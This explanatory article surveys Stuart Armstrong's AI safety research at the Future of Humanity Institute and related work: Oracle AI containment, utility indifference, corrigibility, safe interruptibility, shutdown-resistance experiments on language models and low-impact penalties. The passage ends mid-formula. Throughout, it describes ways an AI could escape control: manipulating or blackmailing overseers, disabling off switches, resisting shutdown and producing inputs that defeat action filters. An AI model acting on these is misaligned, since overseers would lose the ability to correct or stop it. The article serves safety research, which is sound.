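# Stuart Armstrong's technical AI safety research at the Future of Humanity Institute

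## The control problem Armstrong worked on, and AI that only answers questions

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician who worked for just over a decade on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, and the institute turned towards AI around 2011, while Bostrom was writing the book *Superintelligence*. According to Anders Sandberg's insider account, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

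Armstrong wrote his Oxford doctorate on geometry, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Sandberg says FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011, though it had already published a technical report of his in 2010. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on the theory of aligning advanced AI with human goals, also lists him as a research associate on its *Our Team* page. In February 2022 Armstrong announced in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* that he was starting a company with Rebecca Gorman. His FHI fellowship ended the same year, according to ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong*.

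His papers share the premise that a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal is dangerous. Two claims support this premise, and Sandberg credits FHI with formalising both. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, because an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal.

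A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can on average. The robot's utility function might score every possible state of the flat this evening by how clean the floor is. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, say one point per gram of dust collected, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation, such as turning left at a wall. Reinforcement learning means training an agent by trial and error on the rewards its actions bring.

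A vacuum cleaner that earns a point per gram of dust collected scores highest by tipping the dust out on the carpet and collecting it again. That is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner, but an agent that could outplan its owners would also have reason to stop them from correcting the reward function, because the correction would lower its score.

### The 2012 survey of control methods

One response is to limit what the system can do. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the Oracle AI, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. But its answers can still have wide effects, because people act on them. An Oracle that had its own goal and understood its readers well could choose answers that lead them to do what it wants, including releasing it.

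Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, later listed some of the ways an Oracle could get itself released: feigned benevolence, bribery, blackmail, or an answer whose consequences lead to release only several steps later. They also mention informal games in which a person playing the Oracle talked another, playing the supervisor, into opening the box surprisingly often. These games prove little about machines, but they are evidence against assuming that a person who knows the danger will refuse.

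*Thinking inside the box* groups methods of controlling an Oracle into three types: limiting its capability, shaping its motivation, and using several Oracles as checks and balances on one another.

Restricting an Oracle's output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" limits its capability and leaves little room for persuasion in any single answer. But people ask many questions, and twenty questions with three possible answers each allow 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, different sequences of answers. An Oracle that plans across the whole sequence therefore has much more room to persuade than one answer gives it. The restriction also removes most of an Oracle's value. A one-word answer is little help to someone who wants to know how to cure a disease, so users would always have a reason to ask for slightly longer answers.

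Training by human feedback belongs to the motivational family. People rate the answers, and the system learns to give answers that rate well. A rater, however, can only approve of what looks true and useful. Once the system knows more than the rater does, a convincing falsehood can earn as much as the truth. And good behaviour during training is weak evidence anyway, since a system with a quite different goal would behave just as well if it stood to gain from people trusting it later. (Two of Armstrong's other ideas also work on motivation: utility indifference, which adjusts an agent's goal so that it gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely, and low impact, which means leaving the world much as it would have been had the AI never been switched on.)

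As a check, the designers could put the same question to several Oracles that cannot communicate, and compare the answers. Because a question can have many false answers but only one true one, isolated Oracles should be more likely to agree on the truth than on the same lie. This works only to the extent that the Oracles are independent. If they share a design and a goal, each can predict the false answer the others would give and give the same one without communicating.

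Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise discouraging, which seems right. They still thought an Oracle was safer than an unrestricted AI, for two reasons. Keeping a system contained and its answers accurate is a smaller problem than making a free-ranging system safe in everything it does. Several of the other control methods also work only, or work better, on a contained system. But they wrote in the abstract that an Oracle "still remains potentially dangerous".

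### The counterfactual Oracle

Armstrong returned to the question in 2017 with Xavier O'Rourke of the Australian National University, in a paper they revised in 2018. Without estimating how persuasive an AI might be, they assumed that at least one of the Oracle's possible outputs, labelled *e*, leads to its escape, and that escape brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary Oracle would then always choose *e*. Because this is the worst case, a design that holds up under it should also hold for weaker systems.

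Switching the Oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to manipulate. It would remove the incentive to be right as well. The counterfactual Oracle gets round this by making a small, random share of the answers count. It works as follows:

1. The operators ask for the value of some quantity F, for example a company's share price in three months.
2. The Oracle gives an answer, *o*.
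3. With some small probability an erasure happens. Nobody ever reads *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value of F is known, scores the answer and pays out the reward.
4. Otherwise the Oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only then do people read *o*.

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where E is the erasure, I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². Averaged over the erased cases, this comes to minus the variance of F, minus the squared gap between *o* and the mean of F in those cases. Nothing the Oracle writes can alter the variance or the mean, because in those cases nobody reads what it writes. All it can do is close the gap, by answering with the expected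 value of F given that the answer goes unread.

That is also why the AI no longer gains by writing an escape message. People read the message only when the reward is already fixed at zero. When the reward depends on the answer, a program scores the message as a bad forecast.

The drawback is that the Oracle describes a world slightly different from the one its readers live in. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the difference with a small neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an answer was erased, company *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If investors and customers read the answer, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the Oracle's prediction. For example, if the Oracle correctly predicts that a company would earn 6 with the answer erased, and people read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Over training, the error fell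 to zero for erased answers but not for read ones.

That second result is not a failure, because the design exists to prevent an Oracle from making its own forecasts come true. An Oracle scored on the answers people read would do best to announce 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would be perfect, but only because announcing it changed the company's profit. The experiment cannot test the safety claim itself, because a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons is too simple to persuade anyone of anything.

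Several conditions limit the design. The scoring program must check the answer without human help, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure. The scoring program must also be tamper-proof. Finally, the operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle the same question, because the first Oracle could foresee this and would then predict a world in which people had read the second Oracle's answer.

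A deeper worry is that training may not produce a system that maximises this reward. The argument shows only that honest answers are the best policy for a system that does. In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it afterwards. An Oracle with such a goal would be unsafe even though the algebra still holds.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

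Some questions do not suit erasure, because their answers matter only if people act on them. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke went back to limiting the output, but this time they spelled out the conditions. The low-bandwidth Oracle chooses from a list of answers that its designers have already judged safe, which leaves out the message that would bring about an escape. If the question is which of ten companies' shares will do best next week, the list is the ten names, and the reward runs from 1 for naming the best performer down to 0 for naming the worst.

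The Oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer. Otherwise it could gain by spreading a plan over many harmless-looking replies, which was the weakness of the yes-or-no restriction. The choice of question also matters, because people do read these answers. If the Oracle names a share, investors may buy it, and the Oracle then determines the outcome it was supposed to forecast. Good questions are those whose best answer does not change when people read the Oracle's reply.

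Within these limits, the design can handle some subtle requests. Suppose a funder wants to know which research project on a list is most promising. The funder can pay for the Oracle's choice and for another project drawn at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. This judgement can be entirely subjective.

Combining Oracles brings the danger back. Suppose the designers are confident that no 5-bit message can do harm. Five bits allow only 2^5 = 32 different answers, but the question they care about has 2^10 = 1,024 possible ones. They could ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each Oracle would then choose from 32 harmless strings, but the reader would see both halves together, and the designers have not vetted the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. If nobody can tell whether the first half is right until the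 second half arrives, both rewards depend on what happens after someone reads the whole message. A combination that persuades the reader to release the Oracles would then earn both of them a larger reward than the correct answer would.

The remedy is to score the first Oracle and shut it down before starting the second. This limits the method to questions whose parts people can verify one at a time, which excludes many interesting questions.

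### Question-answering AI in an age of agents

Developers have mostly chosen not to limit AI to answering questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan and act on their own across almost any task a person can do. Eric Drexler, also at FHI, had argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that there is often little need for systems with goals, and that engineering and business practice would favour other designs. Sandberg credits the book with anticipating much of what came with language models, but companies have not favoured the designs Drexler expected.

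The 2012 paper gave solving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as an example of a narrow and therefore safer task for an Oracle. Such a task requires only an answer, so a system built for it doesn't need to act in the world. The paper also described physical isolation as reasonably easy, which is plausible for a system that only returns answers. An agent that sends messages or buys things for its owner can't be isolated in this way, because it must be connected to other systems to be useful.

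The most developed current case for AI without goals is the "Scientist AI", proposed in 2025 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors. It would explain data and estimate probabilities, but never act. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. To rule out self-fulfilling forecasts, it could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. This is close to what the counterfactual Oracle does. An important difference is that in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design the Oracle's answer sometimes does go unread, so its prediction can be scored against what actually happens. The Scientist AI would have to rely on its own model to get the imagined world right.

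In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which cites the 2012 Oracle paper and contrasts their approach with it. Earlier work, they argue, tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed. They want to train the system inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. They think unwanted goals come from imitating people, who have goals, and from training on human approval, a method *Thinking inside the box* had already judged inadequate.

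Their Predictor therefore learns from a fixed body of data in which "someone claimed X" and "X is true" are different kinds of statement, so that it learns to explain human writing instead of copying it. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people see it. Separate code that people can audit takes any actions the wider system needs, and it withholds any answer whose predicted harm exceeds a set threshold.

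The main theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

It groups all possible Predictors into bands by how far each falls short of the ideal forecast. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors coordinated in the same direction. They expect C_bad to stay small because nothing in training selects for consequences.

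The bound depends on those two expectations, which so far are supported only by argument. The paper sets out requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, with experiments proposed to test them.

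Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system trained to minimise prediction error might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that the data for each training run are fixed beforehand, so influencing the world can't improve the system's score in that run. Whatever happens after deployment can enter only a later run, as ordinary evidence. This answers the worry about direct incentives well, but it is a weaker answer to the possibility that a goal-directed process arises inside the network by accident. The theorem covers that case only if such accidents are as rare as they suppose. Another objection is that a model's stated answers may not match what it has worked out internally. They claim to solve this partly by requiring the system to give its reasons as explicit statements, each with a probability that must be consistent with the others. They concede that a network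 could still hold beliefs it never states.

The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or deployments in which several Predictors interact, as the two 5-bit Oracles do. It also does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor, and LawZero is now working on agentic extensions.

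## Agents that do not learn to avoid being stopped

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how a sensible intervention can spoil what an agent learns, even when its reward function is correct. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever rain catches the robot outside, someone switches it off and carries it in, so the trip earns nothing. A trip is then worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. It learns from the rescues as if they were part of the job. A more capable agent could learn in the same way to disable its off switch.

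Laurent Orseau was a researcher at Google DeepMind. Armstrong had already tried a different answer to the off-switch problem, six years earlier.

### Compensating the agent

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of betrayal. The detonator offers little protection if the AI can first take control of it or of the person. Armstrong proposed removing the AI's reason to do so by making it value its own destruction exactly as highly as success. Seizing the detonator would then be just an extra step that might go wrong.

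The adjustment is a correction to the utility function u. Take some event, such as the detonation. At any point before it, let U₁ be the utility the agent expects if the event happens, and U₀ the utility it expects if the event does not happen. In every outcome where the event happens, the designers replace u with

v = u − U₁ + U₀

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if someone stops it. Without the correction, it would give up any amount of utility below 8 to prevent an otherwise certain stop. The correction adds 8 to every outcome in which someone stops it, so both cases are worth 10 on average. Armstrong proved that the likelihood of being stopped does not affect such an agent's decisions beforehand. The method is attractive because it works without anyone having to define "betrayal" or understand the rest of the agent's goal.

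Armstrong also warned that the event should be something like a quantum measurement, with a fixed probability. An agent that worked out the result in advance would have to calculate the expected utility of an impossible outcome, which means dividing zero by zero. He added that an agent that rewrites itself might change its goal in situations the correction does not cover.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, with Armstrong as a co-author, applied the idea to a shutdown button. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Their agent has a normal utility function U_N and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down:

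- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If someone presses it, U = U_S + f, where f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

Here E is the expected value given what the agent has done so far. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will give up nothing to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain nobody ever will.

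That certainty causes trouble. If the agent writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even a tiny inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Whatever it loses under U_S, f pays back. (Armstrong's own version of the time avoided this failure, according to the paper, but still led agents to take bad gambles, as if they held false beliefs.)

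The compensation can also give an agent a reason to get its own shutdown button pressed. For example, an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails expects 5 if it simply watches. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the compensation raises the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the coin still lands tails half the time. An agent that could not reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

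The arm works because the agent can link the button to the coin. It could not do that with the quantum measurement Armstrong recommended in 2010, or with the random erasure in the counterfactual Oracle. But a shutdown button is useful only if people press it in response to what the agent does, so it can't be independent of the agent's behaviour. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the expected values might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery and concluded that the shutdown problem was still wide open.

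### Overriding the policy

Orseau and Armstrong studied a narrower problem. When MIRI announced their paper, it explained that interruptibility concerns temporary changes to an agent's policy, while utility indifference concerns changes to its goal. Interruptibility involves no compensation. When an operator interrupts the agent, a different policy temporarily controls its actions, for instance to make a robot step back from a cliff. The learning algorithm treats these actions as if the agent had chosen them itself.

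At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ·I and its own policy otherwise. I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and the designers can set it to 1 whenever an operator presses the button. θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers build into the agent. It starts below 1 so that the agent sometimes acts for itself in situations that call for an interruption and can learn what its own actions would lead to there. It must approach 1 over time so that the agent eventually obeys practically every interruption.

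An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruptions, some such schedule for θ lets its own policy approach the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The definition concerns what the agent has learned to do when it is not being interrupted, since any agent can be stopped by overriding its actions.

A small example shows how an agent can learn to avoid being stopped. The agent has a discount factor of 0.5, so each step of delay halves the value of a reward. In state 1 it can take action b, which earns 0.9 and keeps it there, or action a, which earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a again earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0 there.

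Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If θ is 0.5, the second reward falls from 1 to 0.5 on average, so it contributes 0.25 to the total instead of 0.5. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the total is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, and a higher θ lowers it further. Always taking b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays in state 1 forever, where nobody can interrupt it, and gives up 0.2 compared with the best uninterrupted policy.

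### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table with an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action in each state will eventually bring. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes next)

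γ is the discount, 0.5 in the example. When a Q-learning agent takes action a in state 1, its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, once its estimates for state 2 have settled. It makes no difference if an interruption then forces the agent to take b, because the target uses the best action and not the one taken. With Sarsa, b does enter the target. Taking b in state 2 is worth at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so after an interruption the target is at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Averaged over interrupted and uninterrupted steps, that comes to 1.75 at best, and Sarsa learns to prefer b in state 1.

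Changing one line of Sarsa fixes the problem. The modified algorithm calculates its target using a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption made the agent do something else. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it and Q-learning are both safely interruptible. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state.

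Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to answer the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They used an idealised agent that no real computer could run. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, finds the first that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that environment, with occasional bursts of random exploration. With more frequent exploration and a suitable θ, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense that its average shortfall over time goes to zero. So great ability does not by itself lead to resistance. But they chose an agent that plans as if no interruption were coming, and the proof gives no reason to expect that ordinary training would produce one.

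### What the guarantee leaves out

The robot example assumes that the reward function is correct. If it is wrong, safe interruptibility has a drawback. People usually interrupt an agent because they dislike what it is doing, but a safely interruptible agent is designed to learn nothing from the interruption. A robot whose reward function sends it towards the cliff will head there again after every rescue.

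The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and θ may have to rise slowly. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the schedule θ = 1 − c/log t is sufficient, where t is the number of steps so far and c is at most 1. With c = 1, after a million steps the agent would still follow its own policy on about 7% of the steps when an operator wanted it to stop. A smaller c reduces that share but leaves less room for exploration. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison objected to this dependence on a slow schedule and proposed moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it would keep collecting reward. That removes the loss of reward, but only while the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real environment.

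Orseau and Armstrong left two other cases open. The first is scheduled interruption, such as an hour's shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should prepare for the shutdown by finishing or securing its work, but it will not do so if it acts as if no interruption were coming. The second is policy search, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly instead of working out the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all such methods could easily be made safe.

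### Tests and extensions

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test built at DeepMind. A robot must cross a warehouse, drawn as a grid of squares, to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses a point per step. Its route passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the end of the run. The robot can switch the interruption off by taking a longer route over a button.

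A2C, which learns by adjusting its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicted. But this result depended on the program recording the move the robot actually made when an interruption overrode Rainbow's move. If it had recorded the move Rainbow proposed, Rainbow would have learned that its own move gets it stuck. Leike and colleagues had to change their program to record the actual move, so an algorithm that is safe in theory can easily lose that property in practice.

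Interruptions can also change the joint policy that a group of agents learns. If an operator keeps stopping one robot, a second robot may learn to work around a partner that often stands still, even if nobody ever stops the second one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) extended the 2016 framework to such groups.

The most useful follow-up is probably Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), which covers any situation where something changes an agent's actions before they take effect, including interruptions, safety filters and damaged motors. Q-learning ignores all such changes, and so does Sarsa if its target uses the agent's own choice of next action. If the target uses the action actually taken, Sarsa has an incentive to steer towards situations where the changes matter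 less, for example by disabling an off switch. Methods that search for whichever policy collects the most reward have the same incentive. They also have an incentive to deceive the overseer, by choosing actions that do not trigger the filter or by making the policy look harmless on inspection. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent did learn to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

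Leike and colleagues had explained their result by the textbook distinction between "on-policy" methods such as Sarsa, which learn the value of the policy they are following, and "off-policy" methods such as Q-learning, which can learn about a better one. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction does not determine whether an agent is safe, since one on-policy version of Sarsa is safe. Their analysis also showed that an agent that ignores every change to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging itself.

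### Stopping language models

Developers can stop today's models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out its safeguards from training to release, including a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers the company's research workloads and also stops output if the system itself fails. This mechanism does not depend on what the model has learned, but the 35 seconds start when a person or monitoring program decides to intervene. A model that had learned to avoid being stopped could hide whatever would lead to that decision.

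The 2016 theorems are of little help with such learning, because developers train language models largely with policy-gradient methods, a class for which Orseau and Armstrong left the question open. A policy-gradient method makes the actions in a run more likely if the run earned more reward than usual, and less likely if it earned less. If an interruption prevents a run from earning its reward, the actions that led up to it become less likely, even if they were sensible. Developers could leave interrupted runs out of training, but if people tend to interrupt runs that are going badly, the remaining runs make risky behaviour look better than it is.

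In the review *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that some recent language models have resisted shutdown in artificial tests, though clearer instructions usually reduced or removed the resistance. Safe interruptibility would address only one possible cause of such resistance, which is what a model learns from interruptions during training. A model that has never been interrupted might still work out that it can't finish a task after shutdown.

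The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) addresses that reasoning by proposing to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent reliably picks the better of two runs that end at the same time, but chooses at random between a short run and a long one. Thornley proves that, together with some other conditions, this makes an agent ignore its influence on when shutdown comes. It would plan much like a person who was certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying at any moment. The proposal resembles utility indifference, but an indifferent agent plans as if shutdown will not happen, while Thornley's agent takes into account that it may.

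Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, with Thornley as a co-author, tried to train this with policy-gradient methods. Their agents collect coins in small gridworlds, where a button delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same gridworld many times without remembering earlier rounds, and the reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the coin's value, m the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, i the number of the round, k the number of possible lengths, and a how often the agent has already chosen this length. λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that chose the long run in both of its first two rounds has its third-round reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again, and by about 1.11 if it switches. Because it can't remember what it chose before, the best it can do is choose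 at random.

This worked in the gridworlds. On new layouts, the agents chose fairly evenly between short and long runs, while conventionally trained agents always settled on one. The agents trained with the new method also collected 11% to 18% more of what was available in the run length they chose, perhaps because the randomness kept them from memorising the training layouts. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned the same pattern from written descriptions of gridworlds.

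A harder test gave the language model a chance to weaken oversight by influencing a human overseer. Conventionally trained models took it 91% of the time, and the specially trained ones 47%. An agent that fully met Thornley's conditions should never have taken it, because the other option gave a higher payoff for any given length of run. In a later version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues let models give up some payoff to influence when shutdown happens. The special training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another, but these rates are still too high for the off switch to be reliable.

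Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much reward. Even if a longer run would let an agent collect ten times as many coins, an agent that chooses lengths at random will often pick the short one. The measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best possible run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that in the real world, where chance partly determines when a run ends, Thornley's agents would behave much like ordinary agents that take the risk of shutdown as given, though they have yet to test this.

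Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the literature suggests, because an agent that cares what people want should treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, and so should want to comply. That may well be true, but Thornley's proposal is a backstop for agents whose training gave them the wrong goals, and those agents may not care what people want. The proposal is worth having only if it is easier to reliably make agents indifferent to how long a run lasts than to give them good goals. Thornley thinks it is, because developers can observe a run's length exactly and reward it accurately, but no experiment has yet compared the two.

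## Goals that penalise large effects on the world

An AI whose only goal is to filter spam could do it by shutting down the internet, and one whose only goal is to cure a patient's cancer could kill her along with every cell in her body. The usual response is to add exceptions to the goal, but a more powerful system can do harm in more ways, so the list has to keep growing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a single restriction that would cover harms nobody had thought to list. (Benjamin Levinstein was also at FHI, and they posted the paper online in 2017.) Their AI would maximise

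U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. They wanted u to have a maximum that the AI could nearly reach without much difficulty, and R to have none. Once the AI has done the job it has little more to gain, while further disruption keeps costing it.

The penalty R compares the world with one in which the AI never switched on. To make it possible that the AI stays off, the start signal would pass along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of getting lost. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI would also run in a sealed box so that nobody could see whether it was on. Otherwise, people's reactions to a running AI would count as part of its impact.

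### Measuring impact

Everything an AI does physically changes the world, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small changes grow into large ones. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and so votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count as high impact, because any small event could have swung such an election. Their measures therefore compare probabilities estimated in advance, and effects that the AI can't predict hardly count.

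The measure they called "twenty billion questions" describes the world by a huge list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of answers, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such set:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Suppose the list has only two entries: whether the Shanghai market rises and whether the pressure in Dhaka is above average. With the AI off, each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. A cautious plan shifts these to 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, so R = 0.01. A drastic plan to take over the market and make it rise shifts them to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so R = 0.25. If μ is 100 and the plans score 8 and 10 on the task, the cautious plan is worth 8 − 1 = 7 and the drastic plan is worth 10 − 25 = −15.

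The hope is that any plan for seizing power would disturb at least some of a list of billions of facts. But the formula as written gets weaker as the list grows. With 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each combination has a probability of about one in a million. An AI that settled the answers to ten of them would raise the probability of the most likely combinations to only about one in a thousand, so R would be about 0.001. Adding up the changes across all combinations avoids this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for softer versions of the formula. But the largest change and the sum of changes both have upper limits, so μ would have to be large.

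The choice of facts matters too. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell an argument by Armstrong about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial next to this if impact were measured by the mass displaced. The designers therefore need to know something about what people care about, which the method was partly meant to avoid. Naiff and Goel think this is still easier than specifying human values in full, since people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a big change.

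Another of the paper's measures takes a large set of different utility functions and defines R as the largest difference that running the AI makes to the expected value of any of them. If the set covers roughly everything people might value, a low R means that the AI makes little difference to any of it, for better or worse.

Armstrong and Levinstein also considered how hard the AI would be to detect. If no trace remains of some nineteenth-century Londoner, that person probably had little lasting impact. Similarly, an ideal observer 50 years from now could examine randomly chosen data about the world until the evidence favoured X or ¬X by more than ten to one. An AI that had reorganised the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. (The paper sets R equal to the share of the data needed, but this rises as impact falls, so a working penalty would have to invert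 it.)

### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

People want an AI to have some impact. The obvious way to set μ, the penalty's weight, is to start so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But many small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous action. There may be no safe setting. News that the AI had done anything could affect economic policy or later AI development, so an AI that foresaw this would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

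Alternatively, the designers could exempt the AI's message from the penalty. A simple device would send a random message if the AI stayed off, and R would compare only worlds in which the same message went out. The penalty would still discourage the AI from escaping or gathering resources, but the message could be as manipulative as any answer from the Oracle in the 2012 paper.

For some tasks, R could compare only worlds in which the AI's advice turned out well. Say the AI picks one of a thousand shares, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen share does best, the operators announce it, and R compares only worlds with that announcement. A random pick would lead to the announcement one time in a thousand. The AI can make success far more likely, but must otherwise leave the world much as a lucky guess would have left it.

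In one proposal, a laser must deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the planet would have an enormous impact. So the designers ask one AI, Alice, for the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, for the vertical one. Alice's goal depends only on what happens in worlds where Bob is off, even if Alice is almost certain that Bob is on. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no vertical coordinate, so giving the correct horizontal one has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice escaped or hid something dangerous in its answer, that would change the world even with Bob off, so the penalty would still apply.

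This works only if the AIs are sealed off from each other. Two robots that could see each other would each have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and nobody can predict what they would do. Armstrong and Levinstein wondered whether each AI could instead derive general rules, such as not taking over the world, and give them to a helper that acts on them. But a rule to do nothing if the other AI is off, and to start a nuclear war if it is on, also has low impact as long as the other AI is off. They found no easy way to exclude such rules.

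They listed several other unsolved problems. The AI might find a loophole that its designers had missed. It calculates R from its own probability estimates, so it could lower the penalty by changing how it makes them. An AI that can modify itself also tends to change any goal that isn't a utility function, and R isn't one. Many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Making each AI indifferent to the others, much as in utility indifference, would deal with this, but they called that a patch. They warned that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

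### Penalising lost options

Later researchers looked at what an agent could still do after an action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, all at DeepMind, penalised actions that put possible states of the world out of reach. Their measure is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

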